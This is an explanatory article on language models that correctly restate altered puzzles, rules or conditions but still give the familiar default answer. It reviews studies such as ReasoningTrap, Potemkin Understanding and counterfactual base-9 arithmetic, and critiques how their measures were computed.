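# Language models that restate an instruction correctly but do not carry it out

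## What does it mean for a model to know an instruction and not carry it out?

Large language models usually follow written instructions, but sometimes a model restates an instruction correctly, perhaps in the same reply that breaks it, and still answers as if the instruction were not there. Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases like this, where a model passes a test of whether it understood an instruction but fails the task the instruction was about.

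In the old puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, a farmer must get all three across a river in a boat that holds him and one of them. He cannot leave the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage, so he needs seven crossings. Suppose a user changes the puzzle so that the farmer has only a goat and the boat holds both, which makes the right answer one crossing. The model paraphrases the new puzzle correctly but then answers with the familiar sequence of trips from the old one.

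That example is invented, but real ones are similar. Smith (2024), writing in Mind Matters, described a chatbot whose solution had a man leave his goat on the far bank and return alone. The chatbot then said the goat was never alone. The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* describes a version in which the farmer has two chickens and a boat with room for everyone. Models sometimes proposed five crossings. The most detailed example is in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, by Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025). They took a puzzle about four people, some supplies and a boat that carries 100 kg, and raised the limit to 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated the total load as 290 kg and wrote that this was within the limit. In the same sentence it wrote that they could not all go at once, and it gave five crossings as its answer.

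These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones do better on such material, though not perfectly. *GIM* (2026), a collection of test problems, includes a river puzzle with an added dove that lifts part of the load. Four leading models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged 0.796 out of 1 on it. The graders gave partial credit and the puzzle requires some arithmetic, so the models did not necessarily lose points by repeating a memorized solution.

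### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input is the context: the user's question, any instructions from the developer, and whatever the model has written so far. From the context it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the context, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For an answer of three tokens after a context c,

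P(x₁, x₂, x₃ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × P(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂).

Suppose the model is about to write the number of crossings, and it gives "seven" a probability of 0.6 and "one" a probability of 0.3. If the software always takes the most likely token, the user sees "seven" every time. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, the user sees "one" in about three replies out of ten. The model is the same in both cases, so a single reply is weak evidence of how much probability the model gave the right answer.

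The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers on a huge amount of text so that it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The wolf-goat-cabbage puzzle appears all over the web, usually followed by its solution, so a farmer, a goat and a boat in the context make that solution likely. In instruction training, which comes afterwards, developers train the model on requests paired with good replies, and often on ratings of its own replies. This makes it likely to answer a request rather than, say, add another puzzle to the list. The associations from pretraining largely survive. The default answer is the one a model gives to the familiar version of a task, or without the instruction.

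*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) shows how strong such defaults can be. It tests models on 25 well-known puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The best models tested were close to perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, where they often reproduced the stock solution.

Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes the final answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long ones. Because the chain goes into the context, every later token can depend on it. Claude's remark that 290 kg was within the limit was still in the context when the model sent the first two people across, so it could have influenced that move, but it is hard to tell whether it did.

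### How researchers check what a model grasped

A knowledge check is any test researchers use to show that a model understood an instruction. These tests differ widely in what the model must do to pass.

Restating an instruction is the least demanding test of whether a model knows it. The words are already in the context, and a model can rephrase a sentence about a boat without working out anything that follows from it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant that checks the chain of thought for signs of understanding. A second model compares the first 15 paragraphs of the chain with the question and the correct solution, and one matching step is enough to pass. This is lenient, but a matching step is stronger evidence of understanding than a paraphrase.

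To define something or explain a method, a model must produce a rule that the question does not contain. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) used a market game in which sellers choose locations. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but almost never played one.

A model can compare a task with the version it learned in training, name the difference, and still not accept it. Jang and colleagues gave a model a puzzle with an explicit note that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving stacked discs). The model treated the note as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi instead.

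Judging means evaluating something, for example deciding whether seven river crossings are too many for a man and a goat. A model may be able to do that without being able to produce the right answer unaided. A model can also judge what to do next. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares a model's judgement that a task needs an external tool with whether the model then calls the tool.

Researchers can look for information inside a model without relying on its written answers. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to read a piece of information from the numbers inside the model as it processes a text. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) did this with medical cases and the model Qwen 2.5 7B. The probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2%, while the model's written output caught 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and reports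 a gap of 53 points, but the two figures measure different things. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one. The figure for the written output is a detection rate, which depends on how readily the model labels a case hazardous. The probe could clearly read the information, but the size of the gap is less meaningful than it seems because the measures differ.

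Researchers often test whether a model knows an instruction by asking it in a separate conversation from the one that produced the answer. The result may not show whether the model knew the instruction when it answered.

### The conditional failure rate

To measure the gap, one has to leave out the runs in which the model never got the point. The conditional failure rate is the share of task failures among the cases in which the model passed the knowledge check:

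conditional failure rate = P(fails the task | passes the check).

Suppose a researcher runs the goat puzzle 100 times. The model passes the check in 80 runs but gets the task wrong in 32 of them, so the conditional failure rate is 32/80, or 40%. The calculation excludes the other 20 runs, whatever their answers were.

Jang and colleagues report accuracy among runs that pass their check, which is the complement of this rate. On their altered puzzles, Qwen3-32B with its long chain of thought on passed the check in 96% of runs and answered 38% of those correctly, a conditional failure rate of 62%. With the chain off, it passed less often (84%) but failed only 26% of the time after passing. Comparisons between models need care because each model is scored on a different selection of runs. OpenAI's o4-mini passed the check in only 40% of its runs, and those may well have been the easier puzzles.

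Measuring failures to act on a known answer as a share of all steps can mislead. *PaperGuide* (2026) tested a small model on a choice between three options whose values it first had to calculate. The model calculated correctly in 16.5% of steps and both calculated and chose correctly in 8.3%, so it failed in about half of the steps in which it knew the answer. The comparison model's figures were 13.7% and 5.7%, so it failed in 58% of such steps. As a share of all steps, though, these failures made up 8.2% for the first model and 8.0% for the second, which makes the better model look very slightly worse.

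Comparing two overall success rates is riskier still, because equal rates can hide mismatches in individual cases. In one experimental condition of *Scaffolding the Strategist*, GPT-5-mini described the right strategy in 25.9% of cases and played it in 25.9%, and the paper concludes that the gap has closed. But its own table gives a gap of 14.8% for that condition. The percentages fit 27 cases, with seven described correctly, seven played correctly, and four described correctly but played wrongly. If so, the model played wrongly in four of the seven cases it described correctly. *From Knowing to Acting* could have the same problem. Its summary figure is the share of cases with right judgement and wrong action minus the share with wrong judgement and right action, which equals the overall success rate for judgement minus that for action. For Qwen3-235B, the figure fell from 42.58 points to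 1.96 in the version trained to reason. That could mean that mismatches nearly vanished, or that they now occur about equally in both directions.

The kind of error a model makes also helps distinguish inability from a competing habit. Suppose that 28 of the 32 failed runs of the goat puzzle end in seven crossings, the right answer to the famous version. A model that simply could not count trips would make varied errors, such as giving three or four crossings or putting the boat on the wrong bank. Repeating the famous answer that often is more likely to come from a competing habit.

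Malek and colleagues sorted real errors this way. They altered 97 puzzles to make them trivial and gave them to OpenAI's o1, which got about 39 wrong. In 22 of these, it reproduced the original solution almost exactly. Some errors are harder to sort. Claude's answer of five crossings is wrong for the 300 kg boat, but it doesn't match the original puzzle's answer of nine either. The back-and-forth trips still come from the familiar solution, so a researcher who counted only exact matches would miss its influence.

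### Four explanations

There are four competing explanations for why a model might pass the check and still give the default answer. Each leads to a prediction that the others do not.

Override means that the instruction influences the answer, but not enough to displace the default. Jang and colleagues take this view, arguing that the model fully understands the conditions but falls back on a familiar solution. If they are right, the instruction should have some effect even in the runs that fail. For example, adding the sentence about the roomy boat might raise the probability of "one" from 0.02 to 0.3, while "seven" remains more likely at 0.6.

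According to the disconnection account, the model understands the instruction and can show this when asked, but that understanding plays no part in producing the answer. The model could pass demanding checks, such as explaining that the man and goat fit in the boat together, working out what follows, and correcting someone else's answer of seven crossings. Yet deleting the sentence about the boat from the puzzle would not change the probabilities of "one" and "seven". Only the disconnection account predicts both results.

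If the cause is inability, the model understands the instruction and takes it into account, but cannot perform a step it requires. The failures should then persist when there is no competing habit, and stop when someone supplies the missing step. Malek and colleagues tested the first prediction by retelling 64 of their trivial puzzles as unfamiliar stories with the same logic. All nine models they compared did better on the retold versions, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52%. This counts against inability as the whole explanation, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They had told the puzzle writers to keep editing until large models wrongly gave the old solution, and they kept a retold story only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. Both choices widen the difference, although the second does not directly favour GPT-4o, which wrote none of the retold stories. GPT-4o also still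 failed nearly half of the retold puzzles, and the old wording cannot explain those failures.

One explanation, shallow restatement, is that the model does not know the instruction. It can restate the instruction without understanding it well enough to use it, much as a student can copy out a theorem. Smith holds a strong version of this view, that language models do not understand what words mean at all. If the explanation is right, a model that paraphrases the goat puzzle perfectly should still get simple questions about its own paraphrase wrong, such as who is still on the near bank after the first trip. Smith's chatbots did lose track of the goat, but a model that understood the puzzle and could not keep track of positions would make the same mistake.

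## Do models notice that a puzzle has been changed and still give the familiar answer?

Jang and colleagues built ReasoningTrap, a set of 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles, to test whether models notice a change in a problem and still give the familiar answer.

One of the puzzles alters Fibonacci's rabbit problem. In the classic version, each pair breeds every month once mature, and the number of pairs grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the number never changes. A model answering without a long chain of thought got this right. A reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, decided that the rabbits were "temporarily infertile", and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

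For the mathematics, Jang and colleagues started from 90 problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong school students, and 130 from the hardest level of MATH500, a standard test set. GPT-4o-mini wrote five altered versions of each. A second model, o4-mini, filtered out versions that were contradictory, unsolvable or too close to the original solution, and a person with mathematical training reviewed the rest. This left 34 AIME problems and 50 MATH500 problems from 1,100 candidates. For the puzzles, the researchers changed a premise or dropped a constraint so that the answer became trivial. When this allowed several answers, they added an instruction such as "find the simplest valid solution". The 80 puzzles are variations on only ten classic ones, so they provide far fewer than 80 independent tests.

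The filtering was not strict enough. Of the six mathematics problems that Jang and colleagues print with solutions, two have wrong answers. One asks for every x with (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and the answer key gives x = 3 or x = −1, although −1 makes the denominator zero. The other gives 1/36 as the smallest value of an expression that can go down to 1/84. A third problem asks for the least value of a sum that has no least value. Six samples are too few to show how common such errors are, but these errors penalise careful models. On the first problem, a model gets the point only if it fails to reject x = −1. The printed puzzles have no such errors, so the puzzle results are more reliable.

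### Accuracy among runs that register the change

Jang and colleagues call the accuracy among runs that pass their knowledge check p-pass@1. It is the complement of the conditional failure rate. On the altered AIME problems they compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same family. They ran each of the 34 problems 16 times, which makes 544 runs per model. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

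| | Passed the check | Passed and answered correctly | p-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 411 (76%) | 243 | 59% |
| QwQ-32B | 445 (82%) | 219 | 49% |

The reasoning model, QwQ, passed more often but then got fewer answers right. The 34 extra runs it passed may have been on harder problems, which could explain part of the difference. Even if all 34 ended in wrong answers, QwQ would have been right in 219 of the other 411, or 53%, so harder problems could explain only about four of the ten points.

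Chance could explain the remaining difference. The error margins are 7.8 points for Qwen2.5 and 6.8 for QwQ, so the plausible ranges run from 51% to 67% and from 42% to 56%. These ranges overlap, which does not by itself rule out a real difference. But if these are ordinary 95% margins and the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(7.8² + 6.8²), or about 10.3 points, slightly more than the difference. Both models worked on the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison would be more sensitive. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that QwQ is more rigid than Qwen2.5.

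The puzzles give much clearer results for some models. The first number in each cell of this table is for the ordinary model, or the model with its long chain of thought switched off, and the second is for the reasoning version.

| Model or pair | Passed the check | Correct among those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% → 96% | 74% → 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% → 97% | 74% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 80% → 97% | 66% → 52% |
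| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% → 80% | 80% → 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 94% | 70% → 69% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 73% → 98% | 41% → 39% |

The margins of error here are between 3 and 5 points, so the two Qwen3 results are far outside them. They are also the cleanest comparison, because the same model answers with its chain of thought on and off. Gemini did no worse with its chain of thought on. Long reasoning therefore made some early 2025 models worse at trivial puzzles, but not models in general.

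These findings depend on a lenient check for what Jang and colleagues call "perception". The judge, GPT-4o-mini, passed a chain of reasoning if just one step resembled the reference solution. One altered puzzle asks how to measure 3 gallons with jugs of 3, 5, 4 and 2 gallons, and the first step of its reference solution is that a 3-gallon jug is available. A chain that began by listing the jugs could match that step even if the model never recognized that the 3-gallon jug solves the problem. Long chains often begin by going over the question, which may be one reason why reasoning models passed more often. Any such false pass that ends in the familiar answer is counted as the model noticing the change but not acting on it.

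### How the reasoning drifts towards the familiar solution

Jang and colleagues also measured how much of each chain followed the original problem. They split the chain into paragraphs and converted each paragraph, the original solution and the altered one into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Then they checked which solution each paragraph was closer to. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution.

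Accuracy among the runs that passed the check barely changed up to a ratio of about 40%, then fell steeply. This threshold is less informative than it looks, because a chain that works through the old solution is bound to resemble it and will usually end in the old answer. A paragraph that mentions the original puzzle only to rule it out could also count as contaminated. A more interesting finding is that the ratio rose over the course of the chain in runs that went wrong. The models often started on the altered problem and moved to the familiar one later.

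If the drift causes the failures, stopping the model early should prevent some of them. Jang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B by adding a sentence saying that time was short and the model had to answer now. On the altered AIME problems, p-pass@1 was 33% with no limit, 40% with a limit of 10,000 tokens, 44% with 6,000 and 54% with 2,000. On the original AIME problems, which need long calculations, the same limits reduced it from 75% to 58%, 52% and 31%. So in a good number of runs, the model could have answered the altered problem correctly early on, but continuing led it to a wrong answer. Inability therefore seems an unlikely explanation for those runs.

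The experiment also casts some doubt on the check. With the shortest limit, the share of runs that passed rose from 77% to 90%. This is surprising because the judge read only the first 15 paragraphs, most of which the model would normally have written before the cut-off. Either the judge sometimes saw the final answer in a shortened run, or its verdicts are noisy.

Longer reasoning can help. When Jang and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of o4-mini from low to high, its p-pass@1 on the altered MATH500 problems rose from 39% to 53%. But reasoning can also lower accuracy on tasks that don't involve a famous puzzle. *When Thinking Fails* reports that chains of thought lowered accuracy for more than 20 models on two instruction-following tests, partly because the models neglected simple constraints while reasoning. Some of what Jang and colleagues call rigidity may be this more general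 loss of attention to the instructions.

### Is calling a condition a typo the same as overriding it?

Jang and colleagues sort the failures into three patterns. In the first, which they call interpretation overload, the model keeps reinterpreting a plain sentence until it fits the familiar problem. In the second, input distrust, it treats the wording as the user's typo or translation mistake. In the third, partial attention, it uses only some of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent ones.

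Input distrust does not fit easily with the claim that the model overrides an instruction it understands, because the model would be answering the question it takes the user to have meant. A person who reads "permanently infertile" in an otherwise textbook puzzle might also suspect a mistake. If nine out of ten near-copies of a famous puzzle with one odd clause really were mistakes, a solver who ignored the clause would give most users what they wanted. ReasoningTrap contains only deliberate changes, so this sensible policy would look like disobedience on the test.

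This defence works well for some items. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues include an altered puzzle about three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random, and the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never meet. That wording is odd, since nobody picks a single fixed direction at random, and one model said it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and answered 3/4. Two other models also gave each ant a free choice but did not mention the discrepancy, and their replies do not show whether they noticed it.

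Assuming a typo is much harder to defend in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the note that the model dismissed as a typo said that this was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. People do not type such a sentence by accident. It seems more likely that the model already tended towards the familiar solution and called the note a typo to justify using it.

Telling the model that a problem contains no typos is a direct test of how much suspicion of typos matters. The introduction to ReasoningTrap announces a remedy that restates the problem automatically, but apart from the token limits, the experiments test only added hints. Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typographical errors and that it had to follow the instructions as given. The best of three wordings raised p-pass@1 from 33% to 45% on the altered AIME problems and from 35% to 47% on the altered MATH500 problems,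 with little change on the originals. If the model had failed only because it suspected typos, and if it had accepted the assurance, most of the failures should have disappeared. More than half of the runs that passed the check still failed, though errors in the answer key account for an unknown share of those.

When a model dismisses the changed condition as a typo, it may be making a reasonable guess about what the user meant, or it may be drawn to the old solution. The reply alone rarely shows which. In either case, the model has processed the condition and given a reason to set it aside. This is evidence against disconnection in those runs, because the condition visibly changed what the model wrote before its answer.

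### Studies that infer noticing from the answers

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote the 149 puzzle variants in Phantom Recall by hand, altering numbers or constraints in a way that changed the answer but kept the kind of reasoning. OpenAI's o3 solved 60% of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%. Phantom Recall does not check whether the models noticed the changes, so we can't tell from these scores how often they did.

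In a well-known riddle, a condemned man should choose the room with lions that have not eaten for three years, because they are dead. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed three years to three days. One model repeated the new figure correctly, then wrote that lions could not survive that long and were probably dead, a false claim that made the old answer fit. This could be override, but it could equally be shallow restatement, because the model showed no sign of having worked out what three days without food means for a lion.

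The researchers also had GPT-4o label the individual steps of 50 reasoning chains written by five small open models. Between 18% and 22% of the faulty premises misstated something in the puzzle. A run with a premise like that would arguably fail a proper knowledge check, so it should not count as a knowing-doing gap. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time.

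The reasoning models did better on these puzzles, which looks like the opposite of what Jang and colleagues found. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o did not, and GPT-4o solved only three that o3 did not. But o3 and GPT-4o differ in much more than the length of their reasoning, and the Claude comparison is between Sonnet 4 and the older 3.5 Sonnet. Jang and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in a single model, Qwen3, which is a better test of what the reasoning does.

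Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models answered both versions of each riddle ten times. They averaged 85% on the original riddles and 51% on the altered ones. In 91% of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick.

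The 100 people who took the same test showed the reverse pattern, scoring 51% on the real riddles and 81% on the false ones. This control shows that ordinary readers can answer most of the false riddles. It is weaker evidence that people resist a familiar answer better than models do, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded the few trials in which a participant already knew the riddle. The people therefore mostly had no memorized answer to resist.

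When Fascendini and colleagues gave models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked for the rest word for word, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. For each standard deviation of extra recall, the odds of getting the altered version right fell by about a quarter, which would take a model from 50% to about 43%. This supports the idea that a competing habit of giving the familiar answer causes many of the errors, but it doesn't show whether the models noticed the change first. The researchers asked for a one-sentence explanation with every answer, but they coded these only for whether the reasoning was literal or inventive, not for signs that the model had noticed the change.

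### Altered puzzles and the models of 2026

Two leading models of early 2026 performed very differently in the riddle study, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98% on the real riddles to 35% on the false ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96% to 86%. GPT-5.4 scored 43% on the false ones. After adjusting for the difficulty of each riddle, the scores on the false ones are 30% for Claude and 91% for Gemini. Claude and Gemini had memorized the riddles equally well by the recitation test, so a model that remembers the original well doesn't necessarily repeat its answer.

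On false riddles, the failure had nearly disappeared from one model but was still very common in the others. Fascendini and colleagues note that none of the nine models had an extended reasoning mode switched on, and that the results could differ with one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were also among the models that did fairly well on the river puzzle in *GIM*, so a decent score on one famous puzzle is poor evidence of how a model will do on other puzzles.

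No one seems to have published scores for later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on ReasoningTrap, Phantom Recall or the false riddles. Later models' results on ordinary puzzles do not show whether they notice a change. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% of 255 unaltered puzzles written by people, and Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%. Models at that level still fail some unaltered puzzles because they are too hard, so a future test on altered puzzles will need the originals as a control.

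The closest evidence on the newest models comes from engineering. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models impossible designs, such as a steel beam carrying more than its collapse load. The models had to fill in several quantities and mark the whole problem as "solved" or "cannot solve". The default response that competes with the right answer here is to complete the form, rather than to give the answer to a famous puzzle.

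Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor Opus 4.8 accepted 61 of the impossible designs in the main test. In 27 of those replies the model wrote that the design was past the limit, or printed a limit below the stated load or speed, and still reported "solved", so the evidence that it noticed does not depend on a separate query. Some of these replies are excusable, because three of the four quantities requested for a beam remain valid after collapse and a single label had to cover all four. The original wording also left open which of two beam sections to use at a support, and most of the beams would have held with the stronger one. But when Yang and Wang stated which section to use, Opus 5 still accepted 16 of 20 impossible beams, and in 13 of those replies it stated that the load was too high.

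Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, GPT-6 Astra rejected 69, and none of the three rejected a valid one. Not all new models show this improvement. Gemini 4 Argon calculated the limits accurately when asked for them separately, but rejected only 3 of 20 impossible beams. It accepted 2 and returned no answer for the other 15, mostly because it ran out of time.

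## Can a model state a rule correctly and still not apply it?

A model can get an altered puzzle wrong by giving the famous answer to the original. Many instructions have no famous answer, such as "write a poem about friendship in which the first and third lines rhyme", so a model that can state the rhyme rule and still breaks it must be failing for some other reason.

### Definitions as a test of understanding

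Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by explaining why exams work for people. An exam tests only a tiny part of what a student might have to do with a concept, but that is enough because people misunderstand concepts in a few consistent ways. A student who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question about the definition exposes the mistake.

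The paper puts this formally. Let X be all the texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each text in X a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct, and F is the set of all interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S for which

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

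A person who gets every keystone question right must therefore have the correct interpretation, but this guarantee covers only the interpretations in F. Suppose people understand haikus in just two ways, as 5-7-5 or as 5-8-5. Asking for the definition then shows which one a person has. A language model might have a third interpretation, in which it recites 5-7-5 but accepts any short poem about nature. It would answer the keystone question correctly without understanding haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the same name.

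Mancoridis and colleagues open with an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", so "about" would have worked, but GPT-4o filled in "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", the model seemed to recognize that it doesn't.

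Their claim that no human would give this combination of answers seems too strong. The second and fourth lines of the poem end in "frost" and "lost", which sound a lot like "soft". Someone working quickly could match the blank to the wrong pair of lines and see the mistake as soon as they were asked about it.

For the main test, the researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, first defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts by classifying examples as true or false instances, writing new instances under extra constraints, and editing instances to make them valid or invalid.

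The potemkin rate is how often a model fails these tasks after defining the concept correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. Because a model can get half of the yes-or-no classification questions right by guessing, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the failure rate on them so that guessing would score 1. The 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 28% of those questions wrong.

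The next table gives plain shares of wrong answers. The figures for the three subjects are averages over the seven models.

| | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 27% | 21% | 35% | 28% |
| Writing | 40% | 71% | 16% | 40% |
| Editing | 34% | 42% | 29% | 40% |

The failures are very uneven. Models had the most trouble writing examples for game theory, where Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL got every one wrong. One of these tasks asks for a three-by-three table of payoffs in which all the numbers differ and a given number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. A person who knows the definition might need several attempts on paper, so these failures look more like an inability to construct the example than a failure to understand the definition.

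Models did much better at writing examples of psychological biases. In each task, they had to write a text that showed two biases and avoided a third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got none wrong. A model that had only memorized the definitions should have had trouble with these tasks too. Models did worst at classifying biases, but reasonable readers can disagree about the answers. The models had to judge whether a Reddit poster showed, for example, "naive cynicism", and the answer key was a majority vote of three psychologists.

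The overall figure for editing mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 answers. The writing tasks for literary techniques included constraints unrelated to the technique, such as using no adverbs or including the word "nectar". If a model wrote a good slant rhyme but used an adverb, the failure would be weak evidence about how well it understood slant rhyme.

### Does a correct definition mean less coming from a model?

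Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that questions that show whether people understand a concept do not show whether models do, and that benchmarks built from human exams are therefore invalid measures of a model's understanding. Their results support part of this conclusion well. The models defined almost every concept correctly but got between a quarter and two fifths of the applications wrong, so anyone who takes a model's correct definition as proof that it can use the concept will often be wrong.

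The comparison with people has much weaker support, because the researchers did not give people the same tasks. They only present selected errors that, in their view, someone who understood the concept would not make. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorize a definition and cannot apply it. If that is common, a correct definition does not show that a person understands the concept either. The post's author still guesses that people would do better than the models. The post also halves all three failure rates, although Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the one for classification, so its rates for writing and editing are half what they should be.

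The paper partly answers the complaint about memorized definitions. The researchers simulated stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that passing them made a model only modestly more likely to get ten further questions right. But even a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right in only 35% of attempts.

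A second set of experiments tested whether models' judgments matched their own examples. Each model wrote true and false examples of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether each one was an instance of it. Halving the scores to undo the same scaling gives a mismatch rate of 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. The rate was 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 6 or 7% for DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model it is built on. Long reasoning seems to help models keep their examples and judgments consistent.

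The last experiment gave worse results. Models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded both the answers and deliberately spoiled versions of them. The grades were wrong 31% of the time overall and 33% of the time for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on potemkin understanding, reasoning that any disagreement reveals a misunderstanding somewhere. That doesn't follow, because the rate also counts cases where a model makes an arithmetic slip while grading, or fails to spoil an answer and then rightly marks it correct.

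The study shows that stating a rule correctly is poor evidence that a model can apply it, but it does not show which of the four explanations is right. Shallow restatement is closest to what Mancoridis and colleagues have in mind, but they did not distinguish cases where a model could not carry out the task from cases where it did not understand the concept.

### Adding in base 9

An experiment from the early days of GPT-4 went further towards separating them. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues took tasks that models did well and changed one of the usual assumptions, while keeping the general method the same. The best known of these "counterfactual tasks", as they called them, is addition in base 9.

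In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 14 and 57, one starts with 4 + 7, which is eleven, or one nine with two left over. One writes 2 and carries 1, which gives 72. The default answer is 71, the sum in ordinary base 10.

A model might give 71 because it ignored the words "base 9" or could not interpret them. To test for this, Wu and colleagues kept the description of the number base but asked an easier question, which was what number comes after a given one. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9 but 19 in base 10. They designed a similar check for each of their tasks. The table shows some of GPT-4's results when they asked it to think step by step.

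| Task | Usual version | Changed version | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition in base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Two-digit addition in base 16 | 98% | 74% | 100% |
| Predicting the output of programs that number list items from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Locating objects with the compass turned by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% | 100% |
| Reasoning from premises that contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

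The check makes it unlikely that GPT-4 failed most of the base-9 sums because it did not know what base 9 was. Wu and colleagues asked the check questions separately from the sums and about different numbers, so their results can't be used to calculate exactly how often GPT-4 failed a sum when it understood the base. For a rough lower bound, suppose it misunderstood base 9 in 10% of the sums, as in the check, and got all of those wrong. Since it failed 61% of all the sums, it would have failed about 57% of those in which it understood the base.

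That estimate assumes that a model which can count in base 9 when asked also uses base 9 when it adds. The counting check doesn't establish this, or that the model can do everything addition requires. Counting up by one tests whether a model carries at the right point, but addition also requires it to combine two digits, split the result and keep the carry for the next column. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes one way to add in base 8, which is to convert the numbers to base 10, add them and convert the sum back. A model that uses this method has to get three steps right, compared with one in base 10.

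The other 2023 models provide much weaker evidence. Claude 1.3 got under 1% of the base-9 sums right with step-by-step reasoning, but it also failed more than half of the check questions, so it may not have understood the instruction.

The compass task is a clearer case because it doesn't involve carrying digits. The prompt describes where three objects are in a room and redefines which way each compass direction points. GPT-4 stated the new directions correctly every time it was asked, but placed all three objects correctly in only 9 of 100 rooms. PaLM-2, which was weaker on most of the tasks, did so in 91. At least one language model could therefore do the task well in 2023, although that alone doesn't prove that GPT-4 could.

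GPT-4's score on base-9 addition rose from 39% with no worked examples to 48% with one, 67% with two, 80% with four and 88% with sixteen. Most of its failures without examples were therefore not due to a fixed limit on what it could do. The improvement fits both the inability account, if the examples supplied a procedure the model lacked, and the override account, if they made the model less likely to use base 10.

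Practice seems to explain part of why GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9. The habit of adding in base 10 interferes with all three, so its existence alone cannot explain why base 9 is harder. But the habit may be weaker in some bases than in others. Base 16 uses letters as digits, which could make a model less likely to treat the problem as ordinary arithmetic.

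Wu and colleagues did not test people. They expected that people would also do worse under time pressure but could manage the changed tasks given enough time.

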